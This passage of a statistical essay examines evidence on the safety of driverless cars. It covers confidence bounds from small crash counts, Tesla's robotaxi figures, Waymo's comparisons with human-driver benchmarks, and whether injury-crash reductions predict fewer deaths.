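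Bishop is right about the flip. He then put the 63 per cent figure for human drivers at around one death per 100 million miles, and concluded that self-driving technology was, for the moment, a couple of orders of magnitude worse. The bounds don't support this conclusion. A perfect car with a million miles on record would get the same 63 per cent figure of one per million, because no record that short can give a lower one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that the rule of three is pessimistic by design, and that decision-makers who use it to compare medical treatments may reach incoherent assessments.

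Showing that the cars were worse requires a lower bound on their death rate. At the human rate, the chance of at least one death in a million miles is 1.1 per cent. The lower bound is the rate at which that chance reaches 5 per cent, which is 5.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. So on Bishop's figures, a single death was real evidence against the cars.

However, that result depends on which miles are counted. If every company's test cars are included, and together they had driven 10 million miles, the chance of at least one death at the human rate is 10 per cent, which would not be significant. Similarly, Ladkin pointed out that there had been one fatal crash if only cars meant to drive themselves count, but three if the count includes two Teslas whose drivers were relying on driver assistance. The result also depends on when the count ends. People did the calculation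 that week because somebody had died, and a record that ends with a death will look worse than one that ends on a date fixed in advance.

Ladkin preferred to learn from the causes of individual accidents. His example was the Airbus A320 family of computer-controlled airliners, which had four fatal accidents in a little over five years and 13 in nearly 30, while the fleet grew from a few aircraft to thousands. He credited the improvement more to detailed investigations, and the changes to equipment and training that followed, than to statistics. An investigation can expose a defect after one crash, when a count can show almost nothing. But it doesn't give a crash rate, which is needed to tell whether AVs crash less than people do.

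### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla's taxi service is a current example. It began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in every car, and Tesla started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Tesla has disclosed its driverless miles a little at a time.

Tesla gave the first figure on its July earnings call, as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. By the rule of three, having no notable incidents over that distance rules out rates above 7.9 per million miles with 95% confidence. Tesla later estimated that human drivers have about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have an average of 1.1 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, and about one time in three they would have none. So even if "notable" covers every injury crash, ordinary drivers could easily have matched Tesla's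 record.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), Tesla's new safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, 2.1 million of them in Austin. Waymo has 21 million in the same city. Tesla reports no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and slightly more than 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

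If we accept those figures for now, the three zeros provide very different amounts of evidence. At the human rate, the chance of no injury crashes is $e^{-9.1}$, about 1 in 9,000. The upper bound is 3.0/9.1, or a third of the human rate. For airbags, the chance is 1.7 per cent and the bound is 73 per cent of the human rate. Both results are statistically significant. For pedestrians and cyclists, human drivers would also record zero more than half the time, and the bound is nearly six times the human rate. For deaths, 3.1 million miles is about one-ninetieth of the distance RAND calculated.

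Sources disagree on whether the number of injury crashes is zero. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article based on the reports to NHTSA, counts 24 driverless crashes up to the end of September, one of which put somebody in hospital. Tesla had driven nearly 2 million driverless miles by then. If that crash belongs in the count, the upper bound on the expected number is 4.74. By Tesla's estimate, human drivers would have had about 5.9 injury crashes over 2 million miles. The bound is then 81 per cent of the human rate, so Tesla still passes, but a second injury crash would push the bound above the human rate.

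The full count of 24 crashes looks much worse, at about 12 per million miles, with an exact 95 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 18. RAND's human rates were 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.8 with an allowance for unreported ones. But the two counts cover different kinds of crashes. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found a median speed before impact of 1 mph across all 43 crashes that Tesla's taxis had reported, with and without monitors. One car drove into a water-filled pothole in a parking lot, and another was stopped in traffic when a pickup truck hit it from behind. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often around $1,000, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

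Journalists ran into the same difficulty with the earlier phase of the service. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reported the count up to January, when most of the driving had been with monitors. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an estimate of 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles, and calls this nearly four times the human rate. Fortune (2026) put the rate at four to eight times that of humans. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. The difference between four and eight times comes from the choice of human benchmark, so more Tesla data would not settle it.

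Motorhead also concludes that robotaxi crashes have been rising faster than mileage. The test for two counts can check this for the driverless cars. Of the 24 crashes, nine happened from May to July and 15 in August and September. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) puts the total at 1 million miles on 3 September, so it was probably around half a million at the end of July. By the end of September it was about 2 million, according to ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). About 75 per cent of the miles therefore came in August and September, and at a constant crash rate we would expect 18 of the 24 crashes in those months. Even if the rate were constant, there would be 15 or fewer about 12 per cent of the time. Crashes increased because the fleet was driving much farther, and the rate may even have fallen.

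On 2 December Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included miles with monitors. Dividing the 24 crashes by the new total gives 2.4 per million miles instead of 12, because the total includes miles driven after September, when the crash count ends.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

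All these calculations assume that crashes are independent, which Al disputed. If one software fault can cause many crashes, a crash-free record is weaker evidence of safety than its mileage suggests.

They also assume that the rate is constant, or at least an average over a mix of driving that stays the same. Tesla's mix is very uneven. Its three Florida cities together had 160,000 miles by mid-October, which at the human injury rate would give a 63 per cent chance of no injury crashes. Only 113,000 of all Tesla's miles were in rain. The combined bound therefore applies mostly to Austin in dry weather, on roads without fast traffic. Tesla plans to run the service around the clock and on faster roads, as MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026) reports, and the crash rate may be different under those conditions.

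The last assumption is that nobody chose when to stop counting, or what to publish, based on the result. If a company publishes at any moment before its fleet's first crash, the bound of $3/M$ will still be false at most 5 per cent of the time. The bound is false only if the fleet has driven more than three times its true average distance between crashes, and the chance of getting that far without a crash is 5 per cent. In a simulation by Decision Science News that stopped halfway to the first defect, nearly all the bounds were above the true probability.

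The choice of when to calculate the bound matters more once there have been crashes. Suppose a company recalculates its bound after every mile and announces success as soon as the bound drops below the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding before its first crash. If it crashes first, it can still succeed after one crash, or after two, and so on. The total probability of a false success with three crashes or fewer is about 11 per cent.

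Choosing where to start counting is even more misleading. A fleet that has had 20 crashes has 20 stretches of clean driving, one before each crash. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them is more than three times the average length, which is long enough for the rule of three to give an upper limit below the fleet's true crash rate. A company that can pick its best stretch can therefore usually make its cars look safer than they are. The same arithmetic applies to 20 companies with equally dangerous cars if only the one with the cleanest record publishes its results.

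## Choosing the human benchmark, and what the large records show

Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo and 1.28 according to Teoh and colleagues, though both estimates started from California's police records. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have less than half the human rate by the first estimate and more than twice the human rate by the second. An upper bound on an AV's crash rate therefore means little until we know how researchers calculated the human rate it is compared with.

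### Making the counts alike

AV companies have to report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers don't. Until June 2025, NHTSA's rule covered almost any contact. During the period Teoh and colleagues studied, the damage threshold for human drivers reporting a crash was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, and many people don't report crashes even above that threshold.

In Waymo's case, this difference reverses the comparison. The federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 include 372 crashes on public roads involving Waymo's driverless cars. Over about 50 million miles, that is 7.4 per million, or 83 per cent above the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million. But Teoh and colleagues also applied their test of whether a reasonable person would report each crash, setting aside the cars' expensive sensors and the company name on their sides. They answered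 "yes" for 25 crashes and "maybe" for 39. Together, these 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent below the human rate. Across all companies, only 22 per cent of crashes passed this test.

The filter is subjective, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of its 372 crashes had merited a police report. As a check, the researchers looked at how often the companies' reports mentioned police involvement, and found that 68 per cent did in the "yes" group, 42 per cent in "maybe" and 16 per cent in "no". They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. That's doubtful, because the "no" group is so large that 16 per cent of it is still many crashes. At those percentages, about 83 of Waymo's 372 crashes would have involved the police, which would put its rate 59 per cent below the human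 rate instead of 68.

Waymo's researchers instead add unreported crashes to the human benchmark. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the true number about 1.47 times the recorded number (1 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes, but not to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. The correction is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities.

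Crash rates also depend on where people drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do three-quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their citywide rate is 3. An AV fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown and has 4 crashes per million miles looks a third worse than the humans. But humans driving the fleet's mix of streets would have 5 crashes per million miles, so the fleet is a fifth better. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate in each part of a city according to how much its cars drive there. Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urbanised area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other nearby places where Waymo did not operate at the time.

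This probably explains most of the gap in San Francisco. Without the under-reporting correction, Waymo's benchmark is very close to the other one in Phoenix (1.33 against 1.36 injury crashes per million miles) and Los Angeles (1.69 against 1.75). The two differ more in Austin (2.21 against 1.44) and much more in San Francisco (4.56 against 1.28). Waymo's figure is probably the better benchmark for its own cars in San Francisco, because it reflects the streets they use. But it makes Waymo look better, and it depends on a model that Waymo's researchers helped to develop.

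Both groups leave out freeways. Waymo did little or no driverless driving there in the periods covered, and 22 per cent of the human crashes happened there. The remaining roads still don't match exactly. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, nobody can tell how much this difference affects the comparison.

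Human mileage is an estimate. Between 2023 and 2024, official estimates of non-freeway mileage fell by 18 per cent in Phoenix and rose by 29 per cent in San Francisco, while the number of crashes hardly changed in either city. The calculated human crash rate therefore rose by about a fifth in Phoenix and fell by a quarter in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states reported it. They found that the changes in mileage made no real difference to their overall result, but these changes could still affect comparisons for a single city in a single year.

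Finally, a human benchmark can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. An AV that travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same record as each of those drivers, but it looks twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. RAND's human rate of 1.9 counts crashes, not vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crash rate with it, as with Tesla's 24 crashes, makes the fleet look worse than it should.

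### The results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, was Waymo's first large peer-reviewed comparison. It covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Waymo had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That was an 80 per cent reduction, but Waymo's rate was based on only four crashes. For police-recorded crashes of any severity, the reduction was 55 per cent.

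The 2025 follow-up study covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Jang notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were down by 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent.

In September 2026 Waymo extended the comparison to about 271 million miles driven up to the end of June. It reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. The published rates imply 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58.

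Almost half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169.

The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which people make when they think the other side owes them money. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26, so Waymo's totals were 88 and 92 per cent lower. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles found 76 per cent fewer property claims and no injury claims. An advantage of using claims is that the people who make them have a financial reason to report a crash. But a human driver who runs into the back of an AV usually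 has no valid claim against its owner, so these figures reflect liability as well as crashes.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo | Humans over the same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, injury crashes | 7.1 million | 4 | 20 | 80% (49 to 95) |
| Swiss Re, injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | 26 | 92% (72 to 99) |
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60 to 75) |
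| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68 to 89) |
| Waymo 2026, injury crashes | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Waymo 2026, serious injury or worse | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

These are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known, except in the rows for Teoh and colleagues, who published their own intervals. Human drivers cover billions of miles a year in these cities, so random variation in their crash count is tiny and it is reasonable to ignore it. But the intervals also leave out any error in how researchers constructed the benchmark.

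The studies agree well, but they aren't independent. The 271 million miles include nearly all the driving in the earlier studies. Teoh and colleagues took Waymo's mileage and crash reports as given, but they independently chose the human benchmark and which crashes to count.

The reduction in injury crashes has also been steady. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* gives Waymo's figures for Phoenix and San Francisco after 44 million miles, with 36 injury crashes where humans would have had 190, or 81 per cent fewer. The reduction has stayed steady partly because the human benchmark rose. Between the 2023 study and the 2026 release, Waymo's own rate went from 0.56 to 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark went from 2.80 to 3.77 as the method and the mix of cities changed. Against the old benchmark, the latest reduction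 would be 76 per cent. The increase in Waymo's own rate could easily be chance, since the earlier figure is based on four crashes.

### Austin, and other small numbers

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin. The Austin result does not necessarily mean that Waymo's cars had trouble there.

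The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55 per cent above. The exact interval runs from 0.13 to 3.7 times the human rate.

The same half-million miles can also be used to make Waymo look good. Neither of the two crashes counted as an injury crash, so Waymo had 100 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. But human drivers would have averaged only 0.8 injury crashes over that distance and would have had none 45 per cent of the time, so this comparison, like the previous one, is weak evidence. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes there, 84 per cent fewer than the 68 implied by its human benchmark, with an interval of 71 to 92 per cent.

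Waymo's latest release also includes several reductions of 100 per cent. For example, Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or worse in Los Angeles or the Atlanta area. At the human rate, we would expect about ten in Los Angeles over the distance Waymo drove there, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 23,000. In the Atlanta area we would expect 1.9, and the chance of having none would be 15 per cent.

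Small numbers can make crash rates unreliable for individual types of crash, as well as for individual cities. The 50 million miles included three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above that of human drivers. Over 271 million miles, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists and estimates that human drivers would have had 65.

San Francisco, by contrast, has enough crashes to support a conclusion. Waymo had 25 there, where human drivers would have had 38, and the interval for the reduction runs from 4 to 58 per cent. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may just reflect inconsistency in which crashes reach the police. The human data support this, since 53 per cent of the crashes that police recorded in San Francisco involved an injury or death, against 44 per cent in Los Angeles and 29 per cent in Phoenix. San Francisco's police therefore seem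 to record fewer of the minor crashes, which lowers the human rate and makes Waymo look worse. If we count only injury crashes, the reductions are much closer, at 82 per cent in Phoenix, 78 per cent in Los Angeles and 76 per cent in San Francisco.

### Which human?

All these benchmarks describe the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benchmarks therefore compare AVs with how people actually drive, not how well they could. A crash rate below this average doesn't by itself make an AV "safe".

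Quiggin estimates how much better good drivers are than the average by applying the 80/20 rule twice. By this estimate, 36 per cent of drivers cause 96 per cent of crashes, and the others cause crashes at one-sixteenth of the average rate. His arithmetic is right, but the rule may not apply twice. The first commenter on the Crooked Timber copy of his post doubted that it could. Another commenter, Ben, defended it on the grounds that every segment of a Pareto distribution, which underlies the 80/20 rule, resembles the whole.

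In fact that is true only at the top. In a Pareto distribution, the worst fifth of the worst fifth do cause 80 per cent of that group's crashes, so 4 per cent of drivers cause 64 per cent of all crashes, as a third commenter, SamChevre, calculated. The drivers left over after removing the worst fifth don't follow the same rule. The share of crashes caused by the worst fraction $f$ of drivers is

$$f^{\,c},\qquad c=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.2}\approx 0.139.$$

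For $f=0.2$ this gives 80 per cent, as it should. For $f=0.36$ it gives 87 per cent, not 96, so the remaining 64 per cent of drivers would cause crashes at about a fifth of the average rate.

Crash records also exaggerate how much drivers differ, because crashes are partly luck. If every driver were equally good and averaged one crash in 20 years, fewer than 5 per cent of drivers would have all of the crashes in any year. Quiggin's better evidence that drivers do differ is that their past traffic citations help to predict their future crashes, which couldn't happen if crashes were only luck.

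We can roughly compare Waymo with a good driver without knowing exactly how crashes are distributed. Careful drivers cause fewer crashes, but other people still run into them. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.78 vehicles on average. If one driver is to blame in each crash, then 0.78 of the 1.78 drivers involved, or 44 per cent, are blameless. Someone who never caused a crash, but was involved in other people's as often as everyone else, would therefore have 44 per cent of the average driver's crashes. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo has 32 per cent, with an upper limit of 40 per cent. Waymo's own estimate for injury crashes is 18 per cent.

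So Waymo's record is too good to be explained only by its cars not causing crashes. They must also avoid many crashes that other drivers would cause, which is the defensive driving Quiggin worried AVs might lack. This doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a careful human, because careful humans also avoid crashes that others would cause, and nobody has measured how often.

Measuring the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers would require the number of miles they drive, which no public source records. Waymo has instead built a computer model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, and uses it to judge individual situations. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. According to The Verge Today (2026), the car was doing about 17 mph when it braked. Waymo said that the car had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit the child, and that an attentive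 human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts both drivers at the same speed and models only their reaction times, so it doesn't account for the fact that a careful person who saw children near a school might have slowed down earlier.

The effect of newer cars is easier to estimate, because insurers know the age of the cars they cover. Swiss Re found that Waymo reduced property claims by 88 per cent and injury claims by 92 per cent compared with all human drivers. Compared with human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These figures suggest that a newer car cuts a human driver's injury claims by roughly a fifth, so very little of Waymo's advantage comes from having newer cars.

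Professional drivers might be the most natural comparison for a taxi service. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human-driven ride-hail cars, counting minor crashes too. Waymo's crash rate over about a million miles was lower than the human benchmark, while Cruise's, over about three-quarters of a million miles, was significantly higher.

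### Is it time to stop the trial?

Doctors sometimes end a clinical trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in The New York Times in 2025 that Waymo's results had reached this point, and that driverless cars should be treated as a public health breakthrough. On this view, people still being killed and injured in ordinary cars are like the patients in the placebo group.

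The numbers strongly support the argument. Trials that allow early stopping need a stricter threshold than the usual 5 per cent significance level, often a probability below 1 in 1,000, to make up for repeated looks at the data. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the human benchmark, the Poisson probability of three or fewer serious crashes where we expect 58 would be less than 1 in $10^{20}$. Dependence between crashes could make the true probability much higher, but it would have to be more than $10^{17}$ times higher to reach 1 in 1,000.

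A more serious weakness is that Waymo's trips aren't randomly assigned. In a drug trial, random assignment tends to make the two groups alike, even in ways that nobody has measured. Waymo chooses its service areas, and its customers choose the trips. Researchers can adjust for the streets but not yet for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. There is no sign that Waymo avoids driving in the dark. Of its 64 police-reportable crashes, 41 per cent happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

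Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were 5.6 times too high. The two benchmarks for San Francisco differ by almost that much, so such an error is conceivable in a single city. But the comparison least favourable to Waymo still shows 55 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile overall, and 48 per cent fewer in San Francisco. It uses Waymo's own count, which includes every minor injury that anyone alleged, and the human rate from Teoh and colleagues, which isn't corrected for unreported crashes and includes quieter surrounding areas.

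Empty cars are another reason for caution, because they have no occupants to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes. Among the 33 occupied cars, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury. If the same share of the empty cars' crashes had injured someone, Waymo's injury rate would be about 0.58 per million miles, still 61 per cent below the human rate. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle are down by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

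A robotaxi also drives empty miles to reach its passengers, which a person driving to work does not. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, its crash rate per mile with a passenger is twice its rate per mile driven, so a reduction of 82 per cent becomes 64 per cent. Human taxis and ride-hail cars drive empty miles too, so this matters only when the passenger would otherwise have driven. Waymo says that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent to cause a net increase in crashes. That threshold is too low, because at 18 per cent of the human injury rate, driverless cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes went up.

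In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Schneier compares the trial-stopping argument with an objection that also comes from medicine. A company testing a cancer drug can't escape the rules on clinical trials by arguing that people would have died of cancer anyway, and the objector doesn't see why companies that test cars on public roads should be able to make the same kind of argument. Schneier finds both arguments compelling. They are compatible because the objection is about who may experiment on other road users, and under what rules. Waymo's results could be good now even if it should have needed stricter permission at the start.

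When a trial stops early, doctors start giving the same drug to similar patients. The equivalent here would be deploying Waymo's cars on the kinds of streets where they have already driven. Quartz (2026) reports that catastrophic crashes are rare and that analysts see the restriction to urban roads mapped in advance as a limit of the data. This restriction doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmarks come from the same cities and leave out freeways, but it limits how far the result extends. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in deaths. It also pools miles from many versions of its software, although most of the miles are recent.

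Waymo's results don't extend to other companies. Cruise's record in San Francisco was the opposite of Waymo's, and outsiders can't do the calculation for most companies. IIHS president David Harkey said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS has asked NHTSA to make every company report its mileage in a standard form. As long as reporting is voluntary, a company with a poor record has little reason to publish it.

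## Whether common minor crashes predict rare fatal ones

Waymo has driven too little to test for a difference in deaths, so people infer one from more common crashes. Alexander Hars argued for this approach in 2016 on the website Driverless Future, in reply to Kalra and Paddock's RAND study. Like RAND, Hars calculated that showing self-driving cars match human drivers would take far fewer miles without an injury crash (5.4 million) than without a fatal one (291 million).

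Hars pointed out that minor and fatal crashes are correlated. A car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, so we can learn a lot about deaths from a few million miles of driving. Hars accepted that the correlation would be different for self-driving cars, but found it very hard to think of a plausible reason why a car would injure far fewer people than human drivers do and yet kill significantly more.

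The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* applies the same reasoning to Waymo. Waymo's crash reductions get larger as crashes get more severe, from 68 per cent for police-reportable crashes to 95 per cent for those with a serious injury or worse. If that pattern continued, deaths would be down by at least 95 per cent. Michael Barnard disagrees in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*. Barnard finds Waymo's results promising but thinks strong confidence about deaths will take billions of miles in more varied conditions.

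### The share of injury crashes that kill

Hars's inference has two parts. Let $i$ be the number of injury crashes per mile and $d$ the share of injury crashes in which somebody dies. The rate of fatal crashes is then

$$f=i\times d.$$

A large fleet soon has enough injury crashes to measure $i$ well. We can either use the human share for $d$ or estimate it from the fleet's own few deaths.

The ratio of deaths to injuries for human drivers can be quite steady. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Americans had 1.13 deaths and 78.0 injuries per 100 million miles in 2018, and 1.11 and 77.0 in 2019, or about one death for every 69 injuries in both years.

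We can estimate Waymo's fatal crashes by assuming that the same share of its injury crashes are fatal as for human drivers. That share must count crashed vehicles, as Waymo's benchmark does. The Argument calculates that a human driver is involved in a fatal crash once every 56 million miles, or 1.79 times per 100 million. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles, so about 0.47 per cent of them would be fatal. This is rough, because the fatal figure is national and the injury figure is for streets in Waymo's cities. Waymo had 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles. If 0.47 per cent of those were fatal, it would have had 0.9 fatal crashes, compared with 4.8 for human drivers over the same distance.

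Waymo actually had two fatal crashes over that distance, which makes its own share 1.1 per cent. With only two fatal crashes, the exact 95 per cent interval for the share runs from 0.13 to 3.9 per cent. The table shows how the fatal crash rate changes as we vary the share and hold Waymo's injury rate constant.

| Share of injury crashes that kill | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
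|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (lowest the record allows) | 0.09 | 0.05 times |
| 0.47% (borrowed from humans) | 0.32 | 0.18 times |
| 1.1% (Waymo's own) | 0.74 | 0.41 times |
| 3.9% (highest the record allows) | 2.6 | 1.5 times |

Random variation in the injury count would change any of these results by only about 15 per cent either way, but plausible values for the share of injury crashes that are fatal differ by a factor of nearly 30. Measuring the injury rate more precisely therefore wouldn't help much. Waymo would lose its whole advantage if 2.6 per cent of its injury crashes were fatal, and its record doesn't rule that out.

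### Waymo's fatal crashes

According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), three fatal crashes had involved Waymo's driverless cars by early October 2026, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The earliest was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, when a speeding driver ran into a line of cars at a traffic light. One of them was an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. (The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a backup driver.)

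On 14 September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. Another car then struck the rider and drove off. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian.

In Dallas on 7 August 2026, a driver hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk. The impact pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to the police account in Fox 4 News' *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Waymo reported that its car had slowed to about 5 mph when it touched him.

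These are early accounts, several of them Waymo's own. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a Texas injury lawyer's review of the records, Reyes (2026) warns that they don't settle what caused the deaths. Reyes also found that the Tempe death was the only death among the 1,434 crashes that all AV companies reported to NHTSA for June 2025 to July 2026. That count may already be out of date. On 16 November a speeding truck hit two stopped Waymos at a Phoenix intersection, and *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* reports that one person had life-threatening injuries.

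The count also covers only the United States. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

Waymo's 271 million miles end in June 2026 and include none in Dallas, so only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes count towards them. The exact Poisson interval for two crashes is 0.24 to 7.2 expected crashes. Human drivers would have had 4.8 over the same distance, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of theirs to one and a half times theirs. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance 14 per cent of the time. Including the Dallas crash changes the range little. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of the year, so it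 had probably reached about 300 million by the end of August. Three crashes over that distance give an interval of 0.12 to 1.6 times the human rate.

If fatal crashes continued at the rate of two per 271 million miles, Waymo's advantage would become statistically significant after about five fatal crashes, at around 680 million miles. At 17 million miles a month, Waymo would reach that total in the middle of 2028. Barnard's "billions" of miles would be needed only if the improvement were small.

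People also disagree about how to count deaths in crashes that involve several vehicles. The Argument criticises Zipper for comparing Waymo's fatal crashes, counted per car involved, with human deaths per mile, which makes Waymo look worse. The safety researcher Phil Koopman instead divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. This gives Waymo a third of a death for the Tempe crash and a seventh for the seven-car crash in San Francisco, or just under half a death in total. At one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would have had 3.4 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate is 14 per cent of the human rate instead of 41 per cent. Both figures are based on the same two crashes, and Koopman's is so much lower only because both crashes happened to involve several vehicles.

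One could also count only the fatal crashes that a Waymo caused. According to accounts so far, there have been none in almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND said a fleet would need to drive without a death. At RAND's human rate, the chance of none over Waymo's distance is 5.2 per cent, which is on the edge of statistical significance. But this comparison favours Waymo, because RAND's rate includes fatal crashes caused by pedestrians and cyclists, so human drivers would have caused fewer than it implies.

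### Why an AV's share may differ

Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt that its serious crashes are fatal as rarely as those of human drivers. Waymo counts fatal crashes as "serious injury or worse", so its two fatal crashes should be among the three in that category. Human drivers have about twelve such crashes for every fatal one. If Waymo had the same proportion, the chance that at least two of its three would be fatal is about 2 per cent. Three crashes are very few, and a search for odd patterns in small counts will find some. Still, deaths have not necessarily fallen by even more than the 95 per cent for serious crashes.

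Deaths could fall by less than injuries even if the software has no fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo. As AVs cause fewer crashes, other road users, including drunk and speeding drivers, cause a larger share of those that remain. A car waiting at a red light can't do much about someone who hits the queue at high speed. This wouldn't make the AV deadlier than a human driver, so it isn't the reason Hars was looking for.

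Other differences should lower the share. Many human deaths involve speeding, alcohol or people without seat belts. During the pandemic Americans drove less but more of them died on the roads, and deaths per mile rose by 23 per cent, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes to these behaviours. Alcohol doesn't impair an AV, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. Much of Waymo's driving is on slow streets, and a car at 25 mph has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50. Jang found that front-to-rear collisions make up a much larger part of Waymo's injury crashes than of human drivers'. If these collisions kill less often than crashes at intersections, the human share is too high for Waymo.

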